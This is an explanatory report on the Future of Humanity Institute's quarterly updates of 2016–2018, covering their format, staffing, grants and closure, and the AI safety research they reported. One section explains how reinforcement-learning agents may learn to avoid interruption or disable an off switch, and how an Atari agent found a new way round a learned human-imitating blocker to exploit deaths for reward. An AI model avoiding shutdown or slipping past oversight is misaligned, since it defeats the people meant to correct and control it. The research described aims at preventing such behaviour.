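# The Future of Humanity Institute's quarterly updates, 2016–2018

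## What were the quarterly updates, and what did each contain?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied large-scale risks to humanity and, more generally, the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and was its only director until it closed in April 2024. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy but drew on other subjects. Its *FHI Final Report* mentions computer science and mathematics, and an initial term of only three years. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* traces the founding to a gift from the futurist James Martin, which also created the Oxford school that FHI started out in. Bostrom initially planned to work on human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about very big questions. Work on enhancement declined after the first few years, and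 from about 2011 FHI paid more attention to the dangers of advanced AI, most visibly in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

By early 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) was sorting its work into four areas, which it defined at the start of its first-quarter update and again, in the same words, in the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017). Macrostrategy was the attempt to understand which "crucial considerations" shape what is at stake for humanity's future. A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would change the overall direction of someone's efforts if they took it into account. AI safety meant computer-science techniques for building safer AI systems. AI strategy meant understanding how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends will affect the development of advanced AI. Biorisk meant working with institutions around the world to reduce the risk from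 especially dangerous pathogens. The biorisk definition differs from the others in describing work with outside institutions rather than things to find out. That fits the state of the area at the time, since FHI had hired its first specialist in biotechnology policy, Piers Millett, only in August 2016.

### Earlier reports

The quarterly updates resumed FHI's earlier practice of regular reporting. According to Rice's timeline, FHI published three issues of a *Bimonthly Progress Report* in April, July and October 2006, three months apart despite the title, and a fourth in April 2007 without "Bimonthly" in its name. It then published an achievements report for November 2005 to July 2007, an annual report for the year to September 2009, and a second achievements report for 2008 to 2010.

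After that, FHI seems to have stopped reporting for several years. Rice quotes a promise of a new achievements report within a few months, but could find none that went beyond 2010. The next document is a brief overview from January 2015 called "FHI in 2014". The gap covers the years in which the group turned towards AI, and Rice remarks that it is hard to tell what FHI regarded as its main achievements in that period, apart from *Superintelligence*.

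### The series

Six quarterly updates are known, covering April 2016 to December 2017 except for the last quarter of 2016. The table lists the Annual Review for that quarter instead.

| Issue | Period covered | Published | Approximate length | Main headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2016 | April–June 2016 | Probably by early August 2016 | 500 words | None |
| Autumn 2016 | July–September 2016 | Between October 2016 and January 2017 | Summary only | Unknown |
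| *Annual Review 2016* | All of 2016 | 25 January 2017 | 7 pages | AI safety; AI strategy; Biotech safety; Macrostrategy; Engagement; Organization; The new year |
| First quarter 2017 | January–March 2017 | Spring 2017 | 1,050 words | Key outputs you can read; Key workshops and conferences; Individual research updates; Funding |
| Second quarter 2017 | April–June 2017 | By 6 July 2017 | 1,150 words | Key outputs you can read; Individual research updates; Funding; Recruitment |
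| Autumn 2017 | July–September 2017 | Between October 2017 and January 2018 | 1,250 words | Key outputs from the last quarter; Individual researcher outputs |
| Winter 2017 | October–December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | 400 words | Highlights; Research; Vacancies |

The seasonal titles can be misleading, since "Autumn 2017" covers July to September and "Winter 2017" came out in 2018. Some of the dates are inferred from a listing of posts on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, which appears to be in reverse date order. The Summer 2016 issue is just below a post on a series of AI talks, and Rice dates that post to 5 August 2016. The Autumn 2016 issue is below the Annual Review.

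That listing also includes a two-sentence summary of the Autumn 2016 issue, the only text of the issue found so far. FHI wrote that in the third quarter of 2016 it published three papers, attended several conferences, hired the philosopher William MacAskill, and hosted four interns and a summer research fellow. Only two of the papers can be tentatively identified from other records. One is probably an article on why societies may under-invest in protection against large but unlikely catastrophes, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* dates to July. Another may be a paper by the machine-learning researcher Jan Leike on measuring how thoroughly an AI system has explored its surroundings. Leike posted it online on 16 September according to Rice's timeline, but the Annual Review dates it to November.

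For October to December 2016 the Annual Review is the best substitute, though FHI arranged it by subject rather than date. Its items from those months include a November workshop on new developments in biological engineering, a December working paper on policy for machine superintelligence, and a December workshop on AI safety and blockchain whose guests included Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum. Unlike the surviving quarterly issues, the review also has long lists of the governments, companies and foundations FHI had dealt with, a count of media mentions (around 2,500 in the year, according to Google News), and about a page on organisation and plans.

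No 2018 issue has been found. Another Future of Humanity Institute web listing has job advertisements and two research reports from early 2018 after the Winter 2017 update, but no further quarterly update. The listing is a set of search results, not a full archive, so it is weak evidence that the series had ended.

### The July 2017 issue, heading by heading

The update for the second quarter of 2017 contains nearly every element FHI used in the series, so it is a good one to go through in detail.

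It opens without a heading. It follows the four definitions with two paragraphs on new office space, a planned reorganisation, two arrivals and two departures. FHI wrote as warmly about the people leaving as about those joining, and said that one was going to a neighbouring charity and the other to a doctorate at Oxford.

The next section, "Key outputs you can read", has three paragraphs. The first covers a survey of several hundred AI researchers about when they expected machines to reach various levels of ability. FHI warned that such surveys are not necessarily accurate forecasts. The second paragraph pairs an overview of AI safety funding with a career guide by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at FHI, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours published. FHI said it paired them because the overview had shown slow growth in AI strategy work, and the guide was meant to bring more people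 into it. The third describes a paper on whether advanced civilisations might delay their computing until the universe is colder, which would help explain why nobody has seen any sign of them. FHI then added, with unusual candour for a document partly aimed at donors, that another of its papers, still to come, suggested there might be nothing to explain.

"Individual research updates" takes up more than half of the issue. It has 14 entries under three sub-headings, though FHI had just defined four areas:

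- **Macrostrategy and AI Strategy** has eight entries, beginning with Bostrom's. Since the two areas share a heading, a reader often has to guess which of them a piece of work belongs to.
- **AI Safety** has five. One of these covers three interns together.
- **Biosecurity** has a single entry, for Millett, which also mentions a paper he was writing with a colleague, Andrew Snyder-Beattie. FHI used "biorisk" in its list of areas and "biosecurity" for the heading, apparently for the same thing.

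The entries cover both finished work and work that had barely begun, and some are much more detailed than others. Anders Sandberg's lists a published paper, a report on the statistics of great-power war, several talks, the beginnings of a book, and the episode numbers of a National Geographic television series in which he appears. Owen Cotton-Barratt's is one sentence about a workshop on what could be done quickly if AI abilities grew much faster than expected. Bostrom's names some of his audiences, including the chief executives of leading Chinese technology firms, but describes his policy work only as advising "some key actors".

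Several items also appear more than once in the update. The paper on civilisations waiting for a colder universe appears three times, once among the key outputs and once under each of its two FHI authors. The AI survey and the career guide each appear twice. Counting lines in the update would therefore overstate FHI's productivity.

The wording of the updates is also an unreliable guide to how far along a project was. For example, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" appears in the Annual Review as a paper its three authors "have been finalising". In the update for early 2017, it is finished according to Toby Ord's entry, but Eric Drexler is still finishing it according to his. In July it was described as a future paper, and according to Rice, the published version dates from June 2018. Papers often take that long, and there is no reason to think that anyone meant to mislead, but "finished" in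 these entries probably means something like "we have a full draft".

The "Funding" section is one paragraph that gives FHI's expected spending for the year, an estimate of how long its money would last, the areas where it would use more money, and the name of the person donors should contact. FHI reused almost all of this from the previous issue, changing only the opening, which had announced a new grant three months earlier. The estimate of how long the money would last is the same in both issues, and it is unclear whether anyone had recalculated it.

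In the issue's last section, "Recruitment", FHI invited applications for AI safety internships from people with a machine learning background, particularly from groups under-represented at the institute, and said it expected to advertise more posts in the coming months.

### How the format changed

The first issue, from summer 2016, had a very different format. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) wrote eight short paragraphs under a one-line introduction, with no headings or list of research areas. Most report public work, such as a talk by Bostrom at the Bank of England, evidence to committees of the British and European parliaments, and a paper with the AI company DeepMind that more than 100 media articles had mentioned. The issue contains little about individual researchers' week-to-week work and nothing about money.

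Entries for individuals appear by the first quarter of 2017, when the update has 11, and the July update has 14. In the Autumn 2017 update, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) gave 17 people a heading each and stopped grouping them by area, which makes it the longest of the five surviving texts and in some ways the least organised. The political scientist Allan Dafoe's entry lists about seven activities, including a research agenda that was not yet public. Bostrom's entry is down to two sentences, in which the "key actors" are still unnamed.

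By then, the "Funding" section that had appeared in the first two issues of 2017 was gone. FHI gave no reason, but it may have been because Niel Bowerman, whom both sections had named as the contact for donors, was leaving. The same update reported his departure and Kyle Scott's, and described the pair as core to FHI's operational success over several years.

The next issue (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018) was a third of the length and went back to brief highlights. This time the three highlights were the launch of FHI's Governance of AI Program, a side event at the annual meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva, and FHI's presence at a large machine-learning conference in California. A short research section and some vacancies follow. The staff who used to collect 17 people's news may have left, or FHI may have decided that few readers wanted so much of it.

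Whatever the cause, the Winter 2017 issue contained much less information. Its research section lists three papers, all of which FHI had reported before. The AI survey had been the lead item in July, and was included again because it ranked 16th among the year's most discussed academic papers. A review of deep reinforcement learning (training large neural networks by trial and error to earn a reward) appeared for the third issue in a row. A technical report by Stuart Armstrong had been in the autumn issue. The update contains nothing about what most of FHI's researchers did between October and December 2017.

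### Where the updates appeared

FHI posted the updates on its website, which had a page for its reports, and also offered at least the first-quarter 2017 issue as a PDF. The Future of Life Institute, a separate non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, republished the July 2017 issue. Its *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017), a guest post published on 6 July, reproduced the issue in full and noted that it had first appeared on FHI's site.

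A day later, the EA Newsletter (2017) mentioned the update in one sentence. The newsletter is for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. That edition went to 44,587 subscribers, but many of them may not have read the update, because it was the last of three FHI items in a long round-up of news from about a dozen organisations.

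Readers would most likely have responded on the EA Forum or LessWrong, two discussion sites where many people who followed FHI's work posted. No copy of the July issue has turned up on either site, and therefore no comments on it.

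## How did FHI's staff, money and premises change?

The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in its Annual Review that it had grown by one third during 2016, to around 24 people, so it must have started the year with about 18. The 24 included research associates, many of whom had their main job elsewhere. For example, Allan Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale, and Jan Leike had gone to DeepMind. FHI did not publish how many people were on its payroll, but the number was presumably well under 24.

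The review lists seven hires and three departures, a net gain of four, while the growth figure implies about six. A temporary recruit and some new associates could easily account for the difference. But two of the seven, the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, came to set up a separate institute, and Leike had left for DeepMind before the review came out. The remaining research hires were Piers Millett, Miles Brundage and Carrick Flynn, and the three people who left were probably all researchers. FHI's full-time research staff in Oxford may therefore have hardly grown that year.

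### Arrivals and departures

These are the arrivals and departures that FHI reported, apart from interns:

| Issue | Joined research | Left research | Joined operations | Left operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2016 | Leike, Brundage, MacAskill, Greaves | – | – | – |
| Autumn 2016 | MacAskill (again) | – | – | – |
| Annual Review 2016 (new names only) | Millett, Flynn | Ben Levinstein, Cecilia Tilli, Feng Zhou | Kathryn Mecrow | – |
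| First quarter 2017 | – | – | – | – |
| Second quarter 2017 | – | Sebastian Farquhar | Tanya Singh, Laura Pomarius | Mecrow |
| Autumn 2017 | Dafoe (on sabbatical), Jade Leung (doctoral student) | – | – | Kyle Scott, Niel Bowerman |
| Winter 2017 | – | – | – | – |

The list is probably incomplete. Ben Garfinkel and Carl Shulman first have research entries in the Autumn 2017 issue, but FHI announced neither arrival. FHI (2016) announced MacAskill's recruitment in the summer and then reported it twice more. The number of interns is also inconsistent, since the review names only three for the whole year and FHI's summary of the Autumn 2016 issue includes four.

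FHI's operations team gained two people in 2017 and lost three. Those who left included Scott and Bowerman, who had each been there for several years, so the team lost experience as well as numbers. The newcomers were Singh, a temporary administrator from technology start-ups, and Pomarius, a web officer with a background in design. The team had little spare capacity even before these changes. In late 2016, FHI could not tell a prospective donor what it had spent in 2015 because a member of staff was away.

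By the following spring FHI was looking for someone more senior. *FLI March, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) advertised for a Senior Administrator to run the non-academic side of both FHI and the new Global Priorities Institute, and described FHI as "entering a period of rapid expansion".

Singh stayed much longer than "temporary" suggests. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by longtime FHI researcher Sandberg (2024), quotes Bostrom recalling that Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Bostrom also recalls that Flynn, whom the review lists as a research hire, arrived with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. So the line between research and operations was less clear in practice than in the table above.

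### Counting the researchers

The lengthening lists of individual entries in the Future of Humanity Institute's three detailed updates of 2017 give the impression of a fast-growing research team. Most of the increase disappears once the people who were only passing through, or who mainly worked elsewhere, are taken out:

| Period | People with entries | Interns | Associates, students and visitors | Everyone else |
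|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2017 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| April–June 2017 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| July–September 2017 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The associate in the second quarter is Leike, and the three in the third quarter are Dafoe, Leung and Baobao Zhang, a Yale doctoral candidate who was visiting an Oxford college.

Even the last column is not quite a staff count, because Flynn has no entry in the first quarter, although FHI had hired him in 2016, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie has none in the second, although he has one before and after. Adding them back gives 12, 12 and 13. MacAskill and Greaves never have entries, and FHI did not say on what terms Shulman and Garfinkel worked. Still, the core of the research team seems to have been about the same size in September as in March. The number of interns, students and academics on leave around it grew. These people can matter a lot to a research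 group, but they don't need long-term salaries.

### The 2017 grants

The main financial news in the updates was a grant of "roughly £1.7m" from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. FHI reported it in the first quarter of 2017. The money came as two grants totalling £1,709,374. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives the larger as £1,620,452, and its *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) gives the smaller, for hiring Millett, as £88,922. Open Philanthropy had recommended the smaller one in 2016, so not all of the £1.7m was new that quarter, but it regarded the two as parts of one grant and published them in the same month.

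The two grants were large for FHI, equal to nearly two-fifths of the roughly £4.4m that Sandberg lists from its main backers (the Oxford Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors) between 2005 and 2016. His list leaves out some large research grants, including €2m from the European Research Council and $1.8m that FHI researchers received from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

FHI expected to spend about £1.3m in 2017, or £108,000 a month. At that rate the two grants would last just under 16 months.

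FHI also wrote that its current funds and pledged income should last until early 2020, including three new hires but no further growth. It did not give the amount, but spending £1.3m a year from April 2017 until between January and March 2020 (33 to 36 months) would take roughly £3.6m to £3.9m. This assumes that spending stays level and that the £1.3m already includes a full year's pay for the three hires. If it doesn't, and each of them cost £50,000 a year, the total would be about £0.4m higher. In either case, Open Philanthropy's money was less than half of the total.

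Much of the rest must have been tied to particular people or projects. The Annual Review mentions that a donor, Luke Ding, offered to pay MacAskill's salary for five years and, if nobody else would, Greaves's for four. The European grant was for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty. Since FHI could not move such money to cover shortfalls elsewhere, "until early 2020" was at best an average, and some posts may have been at risk much sooner.

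According to Open Philanthropy, FHI planned to add £1m of the larger grant to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327m, and to spend the remaining £620,000 or so on new junior staff. At the planned rate of spending, the reserves would then last a little over twelve months instead of three. With a year's reserves, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting for the result of a grant application, or promise to keep paying a researcher between grants.

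### What donors thought of FHI

Open Philanthropy's case for the grant relied heavily on Bostrom. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought Bostrom was unusually original, considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output, and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. Beckstead also liked the breadth of FHI's researchers and their collaboration with DeepMind. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI.

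Open Philanthropy's reservations are more informative, and FHI did not report them in its updates. Open Philanthropy had the impression that junior researchers got little attention from senior staff. It thought FHI had limited experience of policy work and somewhat limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology, though recent hires might help. Much of FHI's most influential work seemed to be Bostrom's, but his own research already had funding, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance. Extra money might therefore achieve much less per pound than FHI's record suggested.

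It's hard to know how independent this assessment was. Beckstead had co-written an FHI report with Bostrom and others in 2014, and FHI staff reviewed the page before publication. But the funder was willing to publish that list of reservations, and the worry about supervision came up again as FHI grew.

In December 2016 a private donor comparing AI-risk organisations judged that FHI's best work of the year had come from people other than its founder, Nick Bostrom, and took this as a good sign for its ability to grow. The donor put FHI's spending that year at £1.1m, so the 2017 budget was an increase of almost a fifth. The donor thought FHI's research more likely to prove useful than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group working on the mathematics of AI safety, but leaned towards giving MIRI more money because hardly anyone else would do its kind of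 work.

A year later, FHI asked the same donor to leave it out of the comparison. The donor gave the money to other groups but was disappointed, since FHI's publications that year looked impressive and it would have been a strong candidate. FHI's reason is not public. In each of its first two updates of 2017, it said that it was in a healthy financial position but still accepted donations, so one guess is that it no longer thought small gifts were worth the trouble of an outside review.

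### Offices and reorganisation

FHI had worked since its early years in Littlegate House, a central Oxford office building it shared with other small university groups. The Annual Review said the University would probably provide another suite there, and by July 2017 FHI had secured 50% more office space.

FHI was to share the space with MacAskill and Greaves's proposed Institute for Effective Altruism, which opened as the Global Priorities Institute. FHI did not say how the two institutes would divide it or how large the existing offices were.

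FHI had filled the extra room by October 2019. Sandberg reproduces a floor plan from that month, which he calls "the point of maximal density", and remembers desks in every conceivable space and research meetings with standing room only. In 2021, during the pandemic, FHI moved to Trajan House, a former school that it shared with the Global Priorities Institute and several non-profits.

In the July 2017 update, the Future of Humanity Institute also announced plans to make research management "more modular" and to streamline the operations team. FHI gave no details and did not mention the plans again in later issues. Going by Sandberg's history, "modular" seems to have meant that researchers set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy. In the autumn of 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt was planning training for researchers, and in 2018 he launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career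 researchers two years at FHI. The programme partly answered Open Philanthropy's complaint about junior staff, although Sandberg says the motive was that applicants for FHI jobs had tended to be too narrow in their interests.

### After the updates

Six months after the last known update, FHI received far more money than ever before. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes awards from July 2018 of up to £13,428,434 over three years. That is about £4.5m a year, more than three times what FHI had expected to spend in 2017. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* calls the funding the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

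Both the funder and the University described the new grant as "up to" a maximum amount. Only £6m was committed at the start, and FHI would receive the full amount only if it could find people to hire and the Faculty could process their appointments. In 2017 FHI had used most of an earlier grant to build up reserves, which required no hiring. Open Philanthropy updated the total several times, most recently in January 2021, by which time it had committed $12.25m. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £9.4m, or 70% of the maximum. According to Sandberg, much of the grant remained unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it altogether.

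FHI grew in the meantime. It had 24 people at the end of 2016, including associates. Sandberg says it peaked just before the pandemic at around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. The comparison is imperfect because he does not say whether his figure includes associates.

He thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to manage this growth. An informal structure cannot survive beyond a certain size, he writes, and it is tricky to replace one without either clogging up the administration or failing to delegate. He doesn't say which years he has in mind, but by mid-2017 FHI was already planning a reorganisation while losing its most experienced operations staff, so it seems to have anticipated the problem.

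According to both the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement and Sandberg's history, the Faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. FHI employed people on contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, extended only about 30% of them, so it depended on a steady supply of new recruits. A hiring freeze would have shrunk it quickly even if nobody had chosen to leave.

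The freeze on fundraising may not have been complete. Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3.1m, to be paid through the University, for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers. Perhaps the Faculty made exceptions for existing programmes, or the restrictions tightened gradually. Another $400,000, for administration and operations, went through a separate charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK.

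Neither the Faculty nor the University seems to have explained the freeze publicly. A LessWrong post, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, reproduces Oxford's statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous. In it, Oxford said that closing FHI had been a difficult decision, that FHI had made an important contribution, and that researchers elsewhere in the University would probably continue to work on the subject, but gave no reason for the closure.

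Almost everything known about the dispute therefore comes from FHI's side. Sandberg blames rigid rules and slow decisions, and recalls that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the University had both approved it. He also faults FHI for putting too little effort into university politics, and for making several serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of the University would take its messages.

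## What AI safety research did the updates report?

FHI had employed technical AI safety researchers for several years before the quarterly updates began. Sandberg dates the hiring of Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to 2011 and 2012. Much of the safety work FHI reported from 2016 to 2018 was about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Such a system has to make mistakes to learn, and a person may need to step in before it makes a serious one.

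### Interrupting a learner

Human intervention can change what an AI system learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Its owners would rather it carried boxes. When it rains, which is half of the time, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. This reduces the average reward for going outside to at most 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in and sort. Because interruptions can reduce reward, another system might learn to disable its off switch.

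The proposed solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as something that happens to it. During the interruption, the robot follows a substitute policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. Meanwhile, it should keep learning the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

The formal definition compares the expected reward of the policy the agent has learned with that of the best possible policy. Both are measured from the situation the agent has reached, past interruptions included, assuming there will be no more interruptions. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap shrinks to zero over time, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever substitute policy they impose. In a weaker version, only the average gap has to shrink to zero.

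Orseau and Armstrong applied the definition to two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, when the agent has received reward r and reached a new state s′, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions available in s′.
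- **Sarsa:** r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes in s′.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An interruption changes the action the agent takes next, so it affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to compute its target using an action drawn from its own policy, even when an interruption has made the agent do something else.

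They also give a small example of what goes wrong if an agent takes its interruptions into account. It can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 a step, or get 1 a step on a route through a second state, where an interruption would force it into an action with no reward. With γ at 0.5, the second option is worth 2 without interruptions, against 1.8 for staying put. If interruptions take effect at least half of the time, the second option is worth no more than 1.75, so the agent stays in the first state, where it can't be interrupted.

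The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The designers must have specified the reward correctly. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, and must try every action in every state infinitely often. The off switch therefore has to fail sometimes, so that the agent can keep exploring. Under one of the paper's schedules, an interruption at step t fails with probability c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes the switch more reliable but leaves less room to explore.

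Orseau and Armstrong extend the weaker version of the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. The counterexample holds, but nobody could build this agent. They are also unsure whether the result could easily cover algorithms that search directly for a good policy.

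The Future of Humanity Institute's summer 2016 update accurately described the work as a method for "certain" reinforcement learning agents, a qualifier missing from its earlier news post (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). The paper appeared in the proceedings of that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both pinned tweets about it. By the following spring, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had applied the idea to several agents learning together.

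### Blocking mistakes during training

A safely interruptible agent still needs someone to decide when to interrupt it, and a person can't watch it for the millions of steps it may need to learn a task. FHI's Owain Evans and colleagues worked on this problem in two 2017 papers.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that sits between an agent and its environment. A person can use the program to change what the agent observes, which of its actions take effect and what reward it gets, without knowing anything about how the agent works. For example, if an agent moving around a grid tries to step into lava, the program cancels the move and gives the agent a large penalty.

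The Future of Humanity Institute wrote that this paper explored "possible guarantees of avoiding catastrophic accidents during training". The paper contains a guarantee that a program can block every dangerous action if it has a complete list of the dangerous actions in every state, but this is close to true by definition.

Suppose instead that the person has imperfect knowledge, but their estimates of each action's long-run value are never wrong by more than β, and the program blocks every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best-looking one. The best action is never blocked, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high, so it can look at most 2β worse. Any other action the program allows is at most 4β worse than the best, which is the 2β margin plus an error of up to β in each of the two estimates.

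Abel and colleagues also state the 4β limit for the agent's total future reward, which seems to be a slip. An agent that gives up 4β at every step can lose 4β/(1 − γ) in total, which is 40β if γ is 0.9.

The experiments were small, and a program stood in for the human. One used a simplified version of the video game Pong with a speed limit. Over all of training, an ordinary agent did about five times worse than one that the program stopped from speeding, though it had nearly caught up by the end.

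Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used real people. The procedure had three steps:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any catastrophic action. The agent received a penalty, and a safe action went to the game instead.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little.
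3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

William Saunders and Girish Sastry, whom FHI had listed as interns in July 2017, watched the agents play. Since nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, they and their colleagues chose an event to count as a catastrophe in each of three games, using only events that a player can avoid at the last moment. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

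| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, against one per 200 without oversight |

The agents still learned to play well. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were free to cause them. These agents became more careful but never stopped causing catastrophes completely. In Pong, this seems to have been because the agent forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten as it kept learning. When the researchers switched off both learning and random choice, it attempted no more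 catastrophic actions. An agent may therefore need a Blocker for as long as it continues to learn.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by going on to the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably had too few examples like that, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. It's encouraging that such a small repair helped so much, but in a real setting they would have found the mistakes only after the deaths.

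The amount of human work is a more basic obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as the time to judge one frame, times the number of frames per catastrophic attempt, times the number of attempts the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The total was low because an agent that is just starting to learn blunders often. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might make one attempt in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of nonstop watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game with dangers spread over many rooms, they expected at least a year.

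In July the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported a completed paper on "using human intervention to help RL systems avoid catastrophe". In the autumn it listed the paper as a key output, with links to videos and coverage in *New Scientist*. According to the paper's abstract, the method would not scale to harder environments. FHI left this out of its updates.

The paper later appeared in the proceedings of the 17th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, according to the reference list of *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), which still lists the Abel paper as a preprint. Robotics researchers are still trying to reduce the amount of human work required. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most systems rely on a person to monitor the robot and decide when to take over. Its own system gives those decisions to a second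 learning agent, with a person as backup.

### Asking researchers when AI would overtake people

The survey at the top of the July 2017 update, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), reached a much wider audience. It went to 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016, all of whom had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation didn't mention the subject, which should have made people with strong views less likely to select themselves. Respondents had spent less time in the field than a sample of non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but neither experience nor citations were related to how soon people expected advanced AI.

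The survey's main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Averaging the individual forecasts gave a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier FHI survey, used a less demanding standard and asked about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

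Some respondents were instead asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast gave this a 50% chance only after 122 years, later than the forecast for machines doing every task. Yet machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

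A subtler change of wording also affected the forecasts. Some people named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. The first group's dates for high-level machine intelligence were about 29% closer, after adjusting for differences in background. Grace and colleagues had no evidence on which wording was more accurate, so they averaged the two. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

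In July the Future of Humanity Institute gave only the 45-year figure. Including the 122-year figure would have made its warning about such surveys more convincing. *New Scientist*, *MIT Technology Review* and several leading newspapers covered the survey. The paper was under review at the time of the update and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018.

The median survey respondent put a 5% probability on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. Worry seems to have grown since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though this question differed from the earlier ones.

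AI Impacts, the forecasting group that Katja Grace also belonged to, has repeated the survey several times. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used almost the same questions as in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares its results with those of 2022:

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation |
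|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released to the public between the last two of these surveys. The gap between the two questions was still 69 years in 2023, so a much larger sample did not remove the inconsistency. Another survey took place in 2024, and AI Impacts said in its *FAQ* that the results would be available soon.

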